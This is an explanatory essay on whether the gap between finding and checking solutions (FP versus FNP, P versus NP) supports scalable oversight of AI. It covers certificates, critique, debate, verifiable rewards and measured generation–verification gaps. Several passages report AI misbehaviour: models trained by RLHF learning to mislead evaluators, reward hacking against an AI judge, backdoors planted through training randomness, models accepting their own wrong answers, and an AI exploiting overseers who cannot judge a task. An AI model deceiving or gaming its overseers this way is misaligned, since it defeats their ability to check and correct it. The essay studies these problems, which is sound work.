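# Does the gap between finding and checking solutions (FP versus FNP) support scalable oversight of AI?

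## What are FP and FNP, and what is scalable oversight?

FP and FNP are two classes of problems in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory computations need. FNP contains the search problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and FP contains the search problems it can solve quickly. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. If they do differ, some solutions are much easier to check than to find.

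Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do, or could not fully check, unaided. Many proposals assume that people can check work more easily than they can produce it, and some of their proponents cite complexity theory as support.

### Search problems

One way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051 is to divide it by each prime in turn. The first twenty-two primes leave a remainder, and the twenty-third, 83, gives 8051 = 83 × 97. Checking the pair (83, 97) takes one multiplication. There is a shortcut for finding this pair, since 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but most numbers have no shortcut this convenient. For a 300-digit number with two factors of about equal size, dividing by each prime would take more than 10¹⁴⁰ divisions, while a computer can still multiply the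 two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

*P, NP, and NP-Completeness* (Goldreich, 2008) describes a search problem by a relation, which is a set R of pairs (x, y). A solution to the input x is any y for which (x, y) is in R, often written R(x, y). In the factoring example, x is a number and y is a pair of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is x. So 8051 has the solution (83, 97), and 13 has no solution because it is prime. An algorithm solves the search problem if, for every input x, it outputs a solution when there is one and reports "no solution" when there isn't. If there are several solutions, it may output any of them.

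"Quickly" means in polynomial time, which is when the number of steps an algorithm takes is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or 5n³ for an input of n symbols. The length of a number is how many digits it has, not its value. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² steps, which is polynomial. Trial division on an n-digit number can take around 10^(n/2) steps, which is exponential. With n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Goldreich justifies using polynomials partly because they grow moderately and partly because they are convenient, since an algorithm that combines polynomial-time steps in the natural ways is again polynomial, and the class of polynomial-time algorithms doesn't depend on which reasonable model of a computer one picks.

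A search problem belongs to FNP if it meets two conditions:

- Its solutions are short, meaning that some polynomial in the length of x bounds the length of y. Without this condition, merely writing down the answer could take too long.
- A polynomial-time algorithm can decide, given any x and any proposed y, whether R(x, y) holds.

A problem belongs to FP if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Sorting a list, finding a shortest path through a network and solving a system of linear equations are all in FP. Factoring is in FNP, and so is finding a round trip through a set of cities that stays under a given total distance. No known algorithm solves either in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Every FNP problem can be solved slowly by running the checker on all possible short strings until one passes.

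Textbooks differ on whether the definition of FP should require solutions to be checkable. Goldreich's version doesn't, and he warns that the class therefore contains some unnatural problems whose solutions aren't checkable. One such problem takes computer programs as inputs. Every program has the solution "0", and a program that eventually stops also has the solution "1". Finding a solution is trivial, because "0" always works. But no algorithm can check the proposed solution "1" for every program, since Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will stop. *Class Description*, a catalogue of complexity classes, notes that some authors define FP simply as the functions computable in polynomial time, and that anyone who wants to compare FP with FNP should instead define FP as a part of FNP. Dawar defines it this way in *Complexity Theory*, a set of Cambridge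 lecture slides. Under that definition, every problem in FP is also in FNP, and the open question is whether every problem in FNP is also in FP.

### A formula with two solutions

A second example is more useful than factoring for showing how the theory works. In the satisfiability problem, the input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and a solution is a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. Consider this one:

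(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)

Each bracket is a clause, and all three clauses must be true together. Suppose the proposed solution is (true, false, true), meaning that x1 is true, x2 is false and x3 is true. The first clause is true because x1 is true, the second because x3 is true, and the third because x2 is false. The proposal passes, and checking it took one look at each clause.

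Finding every solution of a formula this small is also easy. If x1 is true, the second clause requires x3 to be true, and then the third requires x2 to be false. If x1 is false, the first clause requires x2 to be true, and then the third requires x3 to be false. The formula therefore has exactly two solutions, (true, false, true) and (false, true, false), out of eight assignments. A formula with 100 variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, but checking one would still mean looking at each clause once.

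A solution such as (true, false, true) can also serve as a certificate, which is a short string that lets an efficient checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever supplied it. Here the claim is that the formula has a solution. The assignment can come from a mathematician, a lucky guess or someone trying to cheat, because whether it satisfies every clause doesn't depend on its source.

### Why FP = FNP exactly when P = NP

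Complexity theorists study yes/no questions, such as "does this formula have a solution?", more often than search problems. P is the class of yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a polynomial-time checker can verify. When the true answer for x is "yes", some short string y, the certificate, must make the checker accept (x, y). When the true answer is "no", no string may make it accept. Goldreich calls these two requirements completeness and soundness, and describes soundness as the checker's security against being fooled.

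FP equals FNP exactly when P equals NP. To prove one direction, suppose FP = FNP and take any yes/no question in NP. Looking for a certificate is an FNP problem, so by assumption a fast algorithm either finds one or reports that there is none. Either result answers the question, so P = NP.

The other half has to get from yes/no answers to an actual solution. Suppose that someone has a fast method for deciding whether any given formula has a solution, but the method only ever outputs "yes" or "no". They can still use it to solve the formula above by fixing the variables one at a time:

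1. Does the formula have a solution at all? Yes.
2. Set x1 to true. The first clause is now satisfied, and what remains is x3 and (not x2 or not x3). Does this have a solution? Yes, so keep x1 true.
3. Set x2 to true as well. What remains is x3 and not x3. Does this have a solution? No, so x2 must be false. No further question is needed about x2, because the previous "yes" guaranteed that one of its two values would work.
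4. With x2 false, what remains is just x3. Set it to true. Does this work? Yes.

The result is (true, false, true). Trying "false" first at each step would have given the other solution. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, so 100 variables take 101 questions instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials.

The same procedure works for any problem in FNP if we instead ask whether x has a solution that begins with a given string. This question is in NP because the rest of the solution can serve as the certificate. If P = NP, a fast algorithm can answer it, and we can build a solution symbol by symbol by asking it repeatedly, so FP = FNP.

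Satisfiability has a further convenient property. Once some variables have fixed values, what is left is again a formula, so the only question anyone ever has to ask is whether a formula has a solution. Theorists call a search problem self-reducible if, as here, one can solve it efficiently given answers to its own yes/no version. Goldreich proves that this holds for the search version of every NP-complete question. (The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for all the rest.)

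Search does not always reduce to the yes/no question. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1992), Bellare and Goldwasser construct a problem in NP for which it does not, assuming that two much larger complexity classes are unequal. Factoring is a simpler example of how a yes/no question can be useless. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so, as Dawar points out, the question of whether one exists is trivial, and the answer "yes" doesn't help anyone find it. It is more useful to ask whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and 64. It doesn't, but it does have one between 2 and 89, and each further question can halve the remaining range until only 83 is left. These examples are consistent with the equivalence of P = NP and FP = FNP, because P = NP would give fast answers to all the questions in NP, including those about ranges.

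### Claims that no solution exists

If a formula has a solution, someone can prove it by writing the solution down. To prove that a formula has no solution, they must show that every assignment fails. Suppose we add two clauses to the running example, (not x1 or x2) and (x1 or not x2), which are both true only when x1 and x2 have the same value. The two old solutions now fail and no new ones appear, so the formula has no solution. Showing someone that seven of the eight assignments fail wouldn't prove this, because the eighth might still work.

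The class coNP contains the yes/no questions whose "no" answers have certificates. One example is "Does this formula have no solution?", because any solution proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" answer has no obvious short certificate.

In small cases, a short argument can replace a full search. With the two extra clauses, x1 and x2 are either both false, which breaks the first clause, or both true, in which case the second clause requires x3 to be true and the third requires it to be false. This proves that the formula has no solution. Some large formulas also have short proofs of this kind, but theorists doubt that any one system of efficiently checkable proofs could provide a short proof for every formula without a solution. Goldreich states this as the conjecture that NP and coNP are different classes. The conjecture implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown the converse.

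A small change to a problem can make its solutions hard to check. Suppose the task is to find 20 people in a large network who all know one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 190 pairs. If the task is instead to find the largest group of people who all know one another, looking at the pairs still confirms that everyone in a proposed group knows everyone else, but it can't confirm that no larger such group exists. Goldreich thinks it quite unlikely that this version has efficiently checkable solutions.

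Some search problems avoid the difficulty because they always have a solution. These problems make up TFNP, a part of FNP that includes finding the full prime factorisation of a number. Goldberg (2022), in *Search problems, and total search problems*, explains that a TFNP problem could be as hard as the hardest problems in FNP only if NP = coNP, so problems such as factoring are probably easier than those.

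### Scalable oversight

AI developers train models rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and training needs a signal that indicates which outputs were good. The textbook chapter *Oversight* contrasts an easy case, the board game Go, with a harder one, writing summaries. The program AlphaGo Zero could learn Go from wins and losses, which a computer can work out from the rules. No such rule determines whether a summary is accurate and interesting, so people have to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the sort of output they preferred.

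The model therefore learns from the judgements, including the wrong ones. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will push the model towards confident wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment that helps to separate the effect of the judgements from the effect of training itself. The researchers trained a model with a truth-based reward, given only for correct answers in a question-answering task and only for programs that passed every test in a programming task. Correctness went up, while approval from human evaluators rose only slightly or even fell. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work increased much less than it did with an ordinary, imperfect reward. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward had taught the model to persuade people even when it was wrong. The comparison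 is imperfect because the truth-based reward did nothing to improve the model's explanations in the question-answering task, and unconvincing explanations led many evaluators to answer "unsure".

The term "scalable oversight" originally referred to a narrower problem, the limited time people have to evaluate an AI's work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot could then score well by sweeping the mess under the rug, even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection. The paper mainly suggests making better use of the few careful inspections available, for example by letting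 the robot request one when it would be most informative, and by learning when the quick checks are reliable. The user in this example is able to judge the office, given enough time.

Later work is mostly about supervisors who might not be able to judge the work even with plenty of time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define scalable oversight as supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. By supervision they mean labels, reward signals or critiques, and they want it to stay reliable after models pass roughly human-level performance, even when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. The supervisor can also be an AI system.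 *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. It lists methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own work. Whoever accepts or rejects the work, whether a person or a weaker AI system, is usually called the overseer.

If the overseers can't judge the work, it is hard to tell whether any such method has succeeded. Bowman and colleagues addressed this with an approach called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenters pick a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experimenters then check those answers with experts or, in this study, an answer key. One task used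 specialised exam questions. The other used questions about a story of around 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer each one. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unassisted scores by up to 36 points. The study was small, with five people and 100 questions per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored far above the rest without help.

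By 2026 the amount of AI output had become a problem too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They also write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

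## How does the gap between finding and checking become an argument for oversight?

An overseer and an AI system can split an FNP problem between them. The overseer sets the task, the AI searches for an answer, and the overseer checks it. If the AI returns (83, 97) for 8051, the overseer only has to multiply the two numbers. The terms of the theory carry over like this:

| Search problem | Oversight |
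|---|---|
| Input x | The task |
| Proposed solution y | The AI's output |
| Relation R | The standard that the overseer's check applies |
| Algorithm that looks for y | The AI |
| Efficient checker | The overseer |
| Certificate | Anything the AI hands over to make the check possible |

This arrangement is appealing because the AI doesn't have to be reliable. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies it to programming and proving theorems, where running the program or checking the proof settles whether it is correct. Sometimes the AI can also supply evidence along with its answer. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook gives the example of linear programming, finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. A large computer can produce both the best solution and a certificate that no other solution is better, and a phone can check the certificate.

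### The premises

As an argument for scalable oversight, the idea needs five premises:

1. There is a relation R that holds between a task x and an output y exactly when y is what the overseer wants.
2. The overseer can check R(x, y) at far less cost than finding y, if necessary with the help of a short certificate.
3. Everything that R depends on is available for the overseer to inspect.
4. The check rejects bad outputs, even when they come from an AI that has learned to get its outputs accepted.
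5. The AI can find outputs that pass.

If all five are true, an overseer can get good work on tasks she couldn't do herself, by accepting only what passes.

The first premise fails if no one can write down a standard that can be checked, the second if there is no short certificate, and the third if the overseer can't see what needs checking. Every problem in FNP has, by definition, an efficient checker, which can't accept a wrong answer because it computes R itself. Human raters and learned models only approximate R, so whether they satisfy premise 4 is an empirical question. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) similarly requires a verifier to be sound, efficient and robust under optimisation, and argues that such verifiers exist today only in formal domains, such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games.

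### The Jacobian counterexample

One result from July 2026 satisfies every premise. It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about maps that turn n complex numbers into n complex numbers using polynomial formulas. The partial derivatives of such a map form a matrix, whose determinant is called the map's Jacobian. If the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, the map is locally invertible, so distinct points that are close enough together always go to different places. The conjecture was that the map must then be invertible everywhere, so that no two points go to the same place.

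Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a short social media post. He had found it with the company's language model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. It is a map of three variables, here called u, v and w, with these three output coordinates:

- (1 + uv)³w + v²(1 + uv)(4 + 3uv)
- v + 3u(1 + uv)²w + 3uv²(4 + 3uv)
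- 2u − 3u²v − u³w

The certificate consists of this map and two points that it sends to the same place. (The published example gives three, but two are enough.) To check it:

1. Work out the nine partial derivatives and take the determinant. All the terms containing variables cancel, which leaves −2.
2. Substitute the point (0, 0, −1/4). The result is (−1/4, 0, 0).
3. Substitute the point (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here 1 + uv is −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two again come to 0.

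The map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, and the map sends two different points to the same place, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called this "an extremely quick verification" and thought that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. The map consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, so the determinant could have had degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, but three general polynomials of this kind have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each).

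Mathematicians could accept the map without understanding why it works. Tao's post gives an explanation they found afterwards, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, which is why three points share an image. Computers had already checked the result before this explanation was found. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

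A map and a pair of points could settle the conjecture only because it was false. The two-dimensional case is still open. If the conjecture is true there, someone will have to write a proof, which may be long and therefore a burden to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes verification as the slow step for AI-written papers, because AI can generate them much faster than referees can read them.

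### Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation

Most work people want from AI has no formal check, so the argument needs the broader claim that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Jan Leike gave the best-known defence of this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he was working on alignment at OpenAI. He planned to have AI do alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) while people concentrated on evaluating that research.

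Leike starts from most computer scientists' belief that P ≠ NP, then moves to everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a match that they couldn't play in. Customers can compare smartphones that they couldn't build. Employers put much less effort into assessing work than their staff put into doing it. He also notes that the principle fails for nutritional supplements. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out what is in the pills, and low-quality products often flood the market. In terms of the premises, the buyers have a clear standard but can't see what it applies to.

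His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When two committees review the same paper, they agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of all papers would still agree on 62.5% of them, mostly on rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since they could make the same mistakes.

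Leike says that these examples don't prove the principle for alignment research, but he gives a separate argument for it. If alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. This would hinder human research too. The argument shows that collective research relies on evaluation, but not that the evaluation is good enough. Researchers can convince one another of false claims, and an AI system might be better than a colleague at producing convincing mistakes.

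He lists several exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work from an adversary may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will miss the flaw in the training code. If code might be dangerous to run, a reviewer has to judge it by reading alone, and rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have disagreed about how common such exceptions are in ordinary work.

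In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental from conceptual alignment research. Much alignment research is experimental and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. People evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, a method Carlsmith considers comparatively weak. Leike's later experience fits this division. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he had moved to Anthropic, he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. He is nonetheless more optimistic than before, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. For instance, they can use automated red-teaming to measure progress on methods for containing untrustworthy models. Such measurements give researchers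 a standard to check work against where they had none, but they don't show that people can evaluate fuzzy work directly.

### Critique

Leike proposes using another AI system to look for flaws in work that people can't evaluate alone. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base, in which a human reviewer will probably miss subtle bugs. But if a second model identifies an input and the line of code that mishandles it, the reviewer only has to confirm the bug, which is much easier than finding it.

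Critique uses the same division of labour, with a critic searching for a flaw in the answer and the overseer checking it. In this new search problem, the input is the pair (x, y), a solution is a flaw z, and the relation holds when z is a flaw in y. Suppose an AI presents 20 people in a network as the largest group who all know one another. The overseer has no efficient way to confirm this, but if a critic produces 21 people who all know one another, she can check the 210 pairs of people and reject the claim.

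If the critic reports no flaw, the overseer learns much less than she would from a confirmed flaw, which is enough to show that the work is bad. She can conclude that the work is good only if she believes the critic would have found and reported any flaw. The claim "this output has no flaw" has the same form as "this formula has no solution", and it too may have no short certificate.

Leike describes a series of levels. At level one, people evaluate the work unaided. At level two, they use an assistant trained on level-one tasks, at level three they use one trained on level-two tasks, and so on. The audience at the talk compared this to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose questions alternate between "is there a y" and "for every z", and Leike accepted the analogy. He emphasises that it is difficult to know which level a task belongs to. An AI might recognise that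 a task is too hard for its current overseers and conclude that it can do whatever it wants.

Some evidence supports the first step up. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike cites, people who read AI-written critiques of summaries found 50% more flaws than people without them. He calls the result surprisingly strong, since the model was not superhuman. But people can judge summaries easily, so the experiment didn't test critiques of work that people couldn't evaluate without help. Debate develops the same idea further.

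### Training on automatic checks

An overseer can use a check to train an AI as well as to filter its work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the check is a program. A common version works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
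3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore improve the AI's search only on problems that the AI already solves occasionally.

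The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the success of such training into a general prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to how easy its solutions are to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

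- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few such tasks for comparison, so the law is better read as a rule of thumb than as a measured proportion.

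Wei thinks that checking a solution can be as hard as finding one, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, while finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He points out that preparation can make checking easier. Someone who writes an answer key or a thorough set of tests does the hard work once, and each check after that takes little effort. He is less convincing when he writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

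The law supports the premise that AI will find outputs that pass the check, but it also means the check has to be more reliable, because training rewards whatever passes. This includes bad outputs that the check accepts by mistake, a problem called reward hacking. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw signs of it in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, when they trained a small model to write fiction using an AI judge with a fixed list of criteria. The judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, but the stories' win rate against those of the untrained model did not consistently improve.

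### How large is the gap in language models?

Researchers have also measured whether language models can check answers better than they can produce them, but they define this "generation–verification gap" in different ways. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the increase in accuracy when a model filters its own answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the difference between how often a batch contains a correct answer and how often the verifier picks one. A large gap is therefore a good sign for oversight under the first definition but a bad one under the second. To avoid this ambiguity, the table gives accuracy with and without selection.

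| Task and model | Who selects | Without selection | With selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 sudoku, Qwen-2 7B | The same model | 2.1% | 2.0% | Song and colleagues |
| 4×4 sudoku, Qwen-2 72B | The same model | 8.8% | 25.8% | Song and colleagues |
| Trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B | The same model | 41.5% | 41.7% | Song and colleagues |
| Four maths, science and knowledge tests, Llama 3.3 70B | Majority vote | 68.4% | 72.2% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
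| The same four tests | 33 other models combined | 68.4% | 87.7% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| The same four tests | A perfect verifier | 68.4% | 91.9% | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model judge each one. Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check, at least when the grids can be any size. Checking a completed 4×4 grid only means looking at four rows, four columns and four blocks, but the smaller model still gained nothing from checking its own grids. So a check that is trivial for a computer program can be too hard for a particular overseer. On the trivia questions, even the largest model gained almost nothing. The researchers had expected this, because a model that lacks a fact has little to check an answer against.

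The researchers also had models check each other's work. Stronger verifiers produced larger gains, but any given verifier helped stronger generators less, because their mistakes were harder to detect. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the overseer is supposed to be the weaker party. The researchers also found no guarantee that a smaller model would improve a larger one's results.

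Combining weak verifiers can do much better. Weaver, a system built by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates the accuracy of each of its 33 verifiers, mostly from how they agree and disagree, and weights their votes accordingly. It achieved most of the gain that a perfect verifier would have. But running dozens of models on each of 100 answers takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate the combined verdicts. This model kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%. Agentic work has similar room for improvement. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect verifier, choosing among the attempts of every system on the leaderboard, would solve 98.9% of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for AI agents.

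Models are particularly poor at checking themselves. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Self-checking helped least, checking by a model from a different family helped most, and the gains were largest in mathematics and logic. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Self-checking may have helped little because newer models already check themselves as they work, as Qwen3 models did in 96% of their outputs. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias in questions about medical images. Models accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, even when the source of each answer was hidden.

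Evidence from mathematical proofs is more encouraging for weaker overseers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared how well models judged human-graded, competition-level proofs. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With better prompts, a 35-billion-parameter model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

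Some reported gaps between finding and checking have nothing to do with P and NP. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational gaps from factual and aesthetic ones. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. This comparison makes checking look better than it is, since anyone can get half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right by guessing. The model was also drawing on the same memory in both cases, so its "yes" is not a certificate that anyone else could check. They also trained smaller models on an invented fact and then on a changed version of it. The models gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one.

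Motwani and colleagues found a gap between writing good stories and recognising them. A small model wrote several stories, compared them in pairs and picked the best, and GPT-5.2 preferred these picks to the model's ordinary stories. The researchers then trained the model on its own pairwise judgements, adding a new criterion every 100 steps so that it couldn't adapt to a fixed list. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This shows that a checker can be useful without a formal relation R, but it leaves open whether readers' preferences are the right standard.

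In all these experiments, the model is given something to judge. AI systems increasingly also write the standard for judging, which is a different skill. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models that were good at judging whether a given program was correct wrote test suites that accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. The suites often enforced unstated requirements. When the prompt contained an exact rule, the same models turned it into working code almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in deriving a standard from prose and examples. Newer models have the same weakness. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1 on a scale where perfect agreement is 100. The models' checkers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones.

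An overseer who only wants to keep out bad work might tolerate a checker that rejects too much. Such a checker does more harm in training, because the AI learns to satisfy requirements that nobody intended. Reviewing the checker's standard may not reveal the problem. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models noticed a wrong answer on the list six to seven times as often as they noticed that a right answer was missing.

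## What would P ≠ NP tell an overseer, and what would it not?

The comparison between FNP and oversight combines two claims. The first is that solutions are easy to check, which is true of every problem in FNP by definition. The second is that solutions to some of these problems are hard to find, which would be true if P ≠ NP. The safety of checking depends only on the first claim.

### If P equalled NP

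If someone proved that P = NP and published a fast factoring algorithm, one multiplication would still confirm that 8051 = 83 × 97. The check doesn't depend on who found the solution or how long the search took, because the checker computes R itself.

By the same reasoning, a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't make any check more reliable. It also wouldn't help anyone write a standard for good alignment research, or help buyers of nutritional supplements find out what is in the pills.

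If solutions are hard to find, the overseer has a reason to delegate. If finding a solution were about as easy as checking one, she could do the work herself. She could also settle questions that have no known short certificate. A fast algorithm for deciding whether a formula has a solution would also tell her when it has none, and a fast algorithm for deciding whether there is a group of 21 people who all know one another could confirm that a group of 20 is the largest. So an overseer who cared only about checking would prefer P = NP, especially if she had to search for the rare inputs on which an AI misbehaves.

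Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, would also prefer P = NP to be true. He writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that P = NP with an efficient algorithm would help solve many difficult problems, including curing diseases. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch doubts that civilisation would come through the transition well, because cryptography would break first.

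Cryptography is the main exception to the rule that checks work whether or not finding solutions is hard. Anyone with a sender's public key can quickly confirm that a digital signature fits a message. But the recipient wants to know that the holder of the private key produced the signature, and this follows only if finding a valid signature without that key is hard. If someone had a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, recipients could still confirm that a signature fits, but this would no longer identify the signer. An overseer who relies on signatures to protect the logs of an AI's actions therefore needs finding to be hard. A proof that P = NP might not break signatures immediately, though. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory but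 not necessarily in practice.

### Worst cases and growth rates

P ≠ NP would mean that every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, but those inputs might never come up in anyone's work. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true even if satisfiability solvers and neural networks work fine on the problems people care about. An overseer who learns that her task is a case of an NP-complete problem therefore hasn't learned that her case is hard. Factoring also has easy cases, such as 8051, which can be factored into 83 × 97 by noticing that it equals 90² − 7².

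P ≠ NP is also a claim about how running time grows, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for inputs up to any fixed size. For example, there are only finitely many formulas with at most 100 variables and no repeated clauses, so a program could in principle store all their answers in a table. The table would be far too large to build, but P ≠ NP doesn't rule it out. Even if P = NP, the algorithm might take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of ten symbols.

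The definition of FNP has the same weakness. It guarantees a polynomial-time checker, but a person works much more slowly than a computer. A person checking an assignment for a formula with a million clauses, at one clause per second, would need more than eleven days without a break.

### A trained model is an efficient algorithm

A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, and it writes a limited number of words. When it solves a problem, it therefore does so with an efficient computation, at least for that input. If some method of building and running such models solved every satisfiability problem using only a polynomial amount of computation, P would equal NP.

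This makes P ≠ NP an awkward basis for oversight. The argument for delegating depends on there being tasks that the AI can do and the overseer can't. But if P ≠ NP, neither a person nor a neural network can solve certain problems efficiently. The difference in what they can do comes from knowledge, skill, computing power and the work already done in training. For example, nothing about P and NP implied that Fable 5 could find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

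An efficient algorithm also doesn't have to resemble a search. Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a made-up method from Gasarch for detecting a clique, a group of people in a network who all know one another. The method computes certain numbers (the eigenvalues) from the table of who knows whom, then checks whether two of them, at prime-numbered positions, differ by more than a set amount. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every method of this sort. Fortnow's December post adds that the proof would also have to show that every possible setting of a neural network's weights fails. An overseer who has a certificate can check it without knowing which method produced it.

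### The ratio of costs

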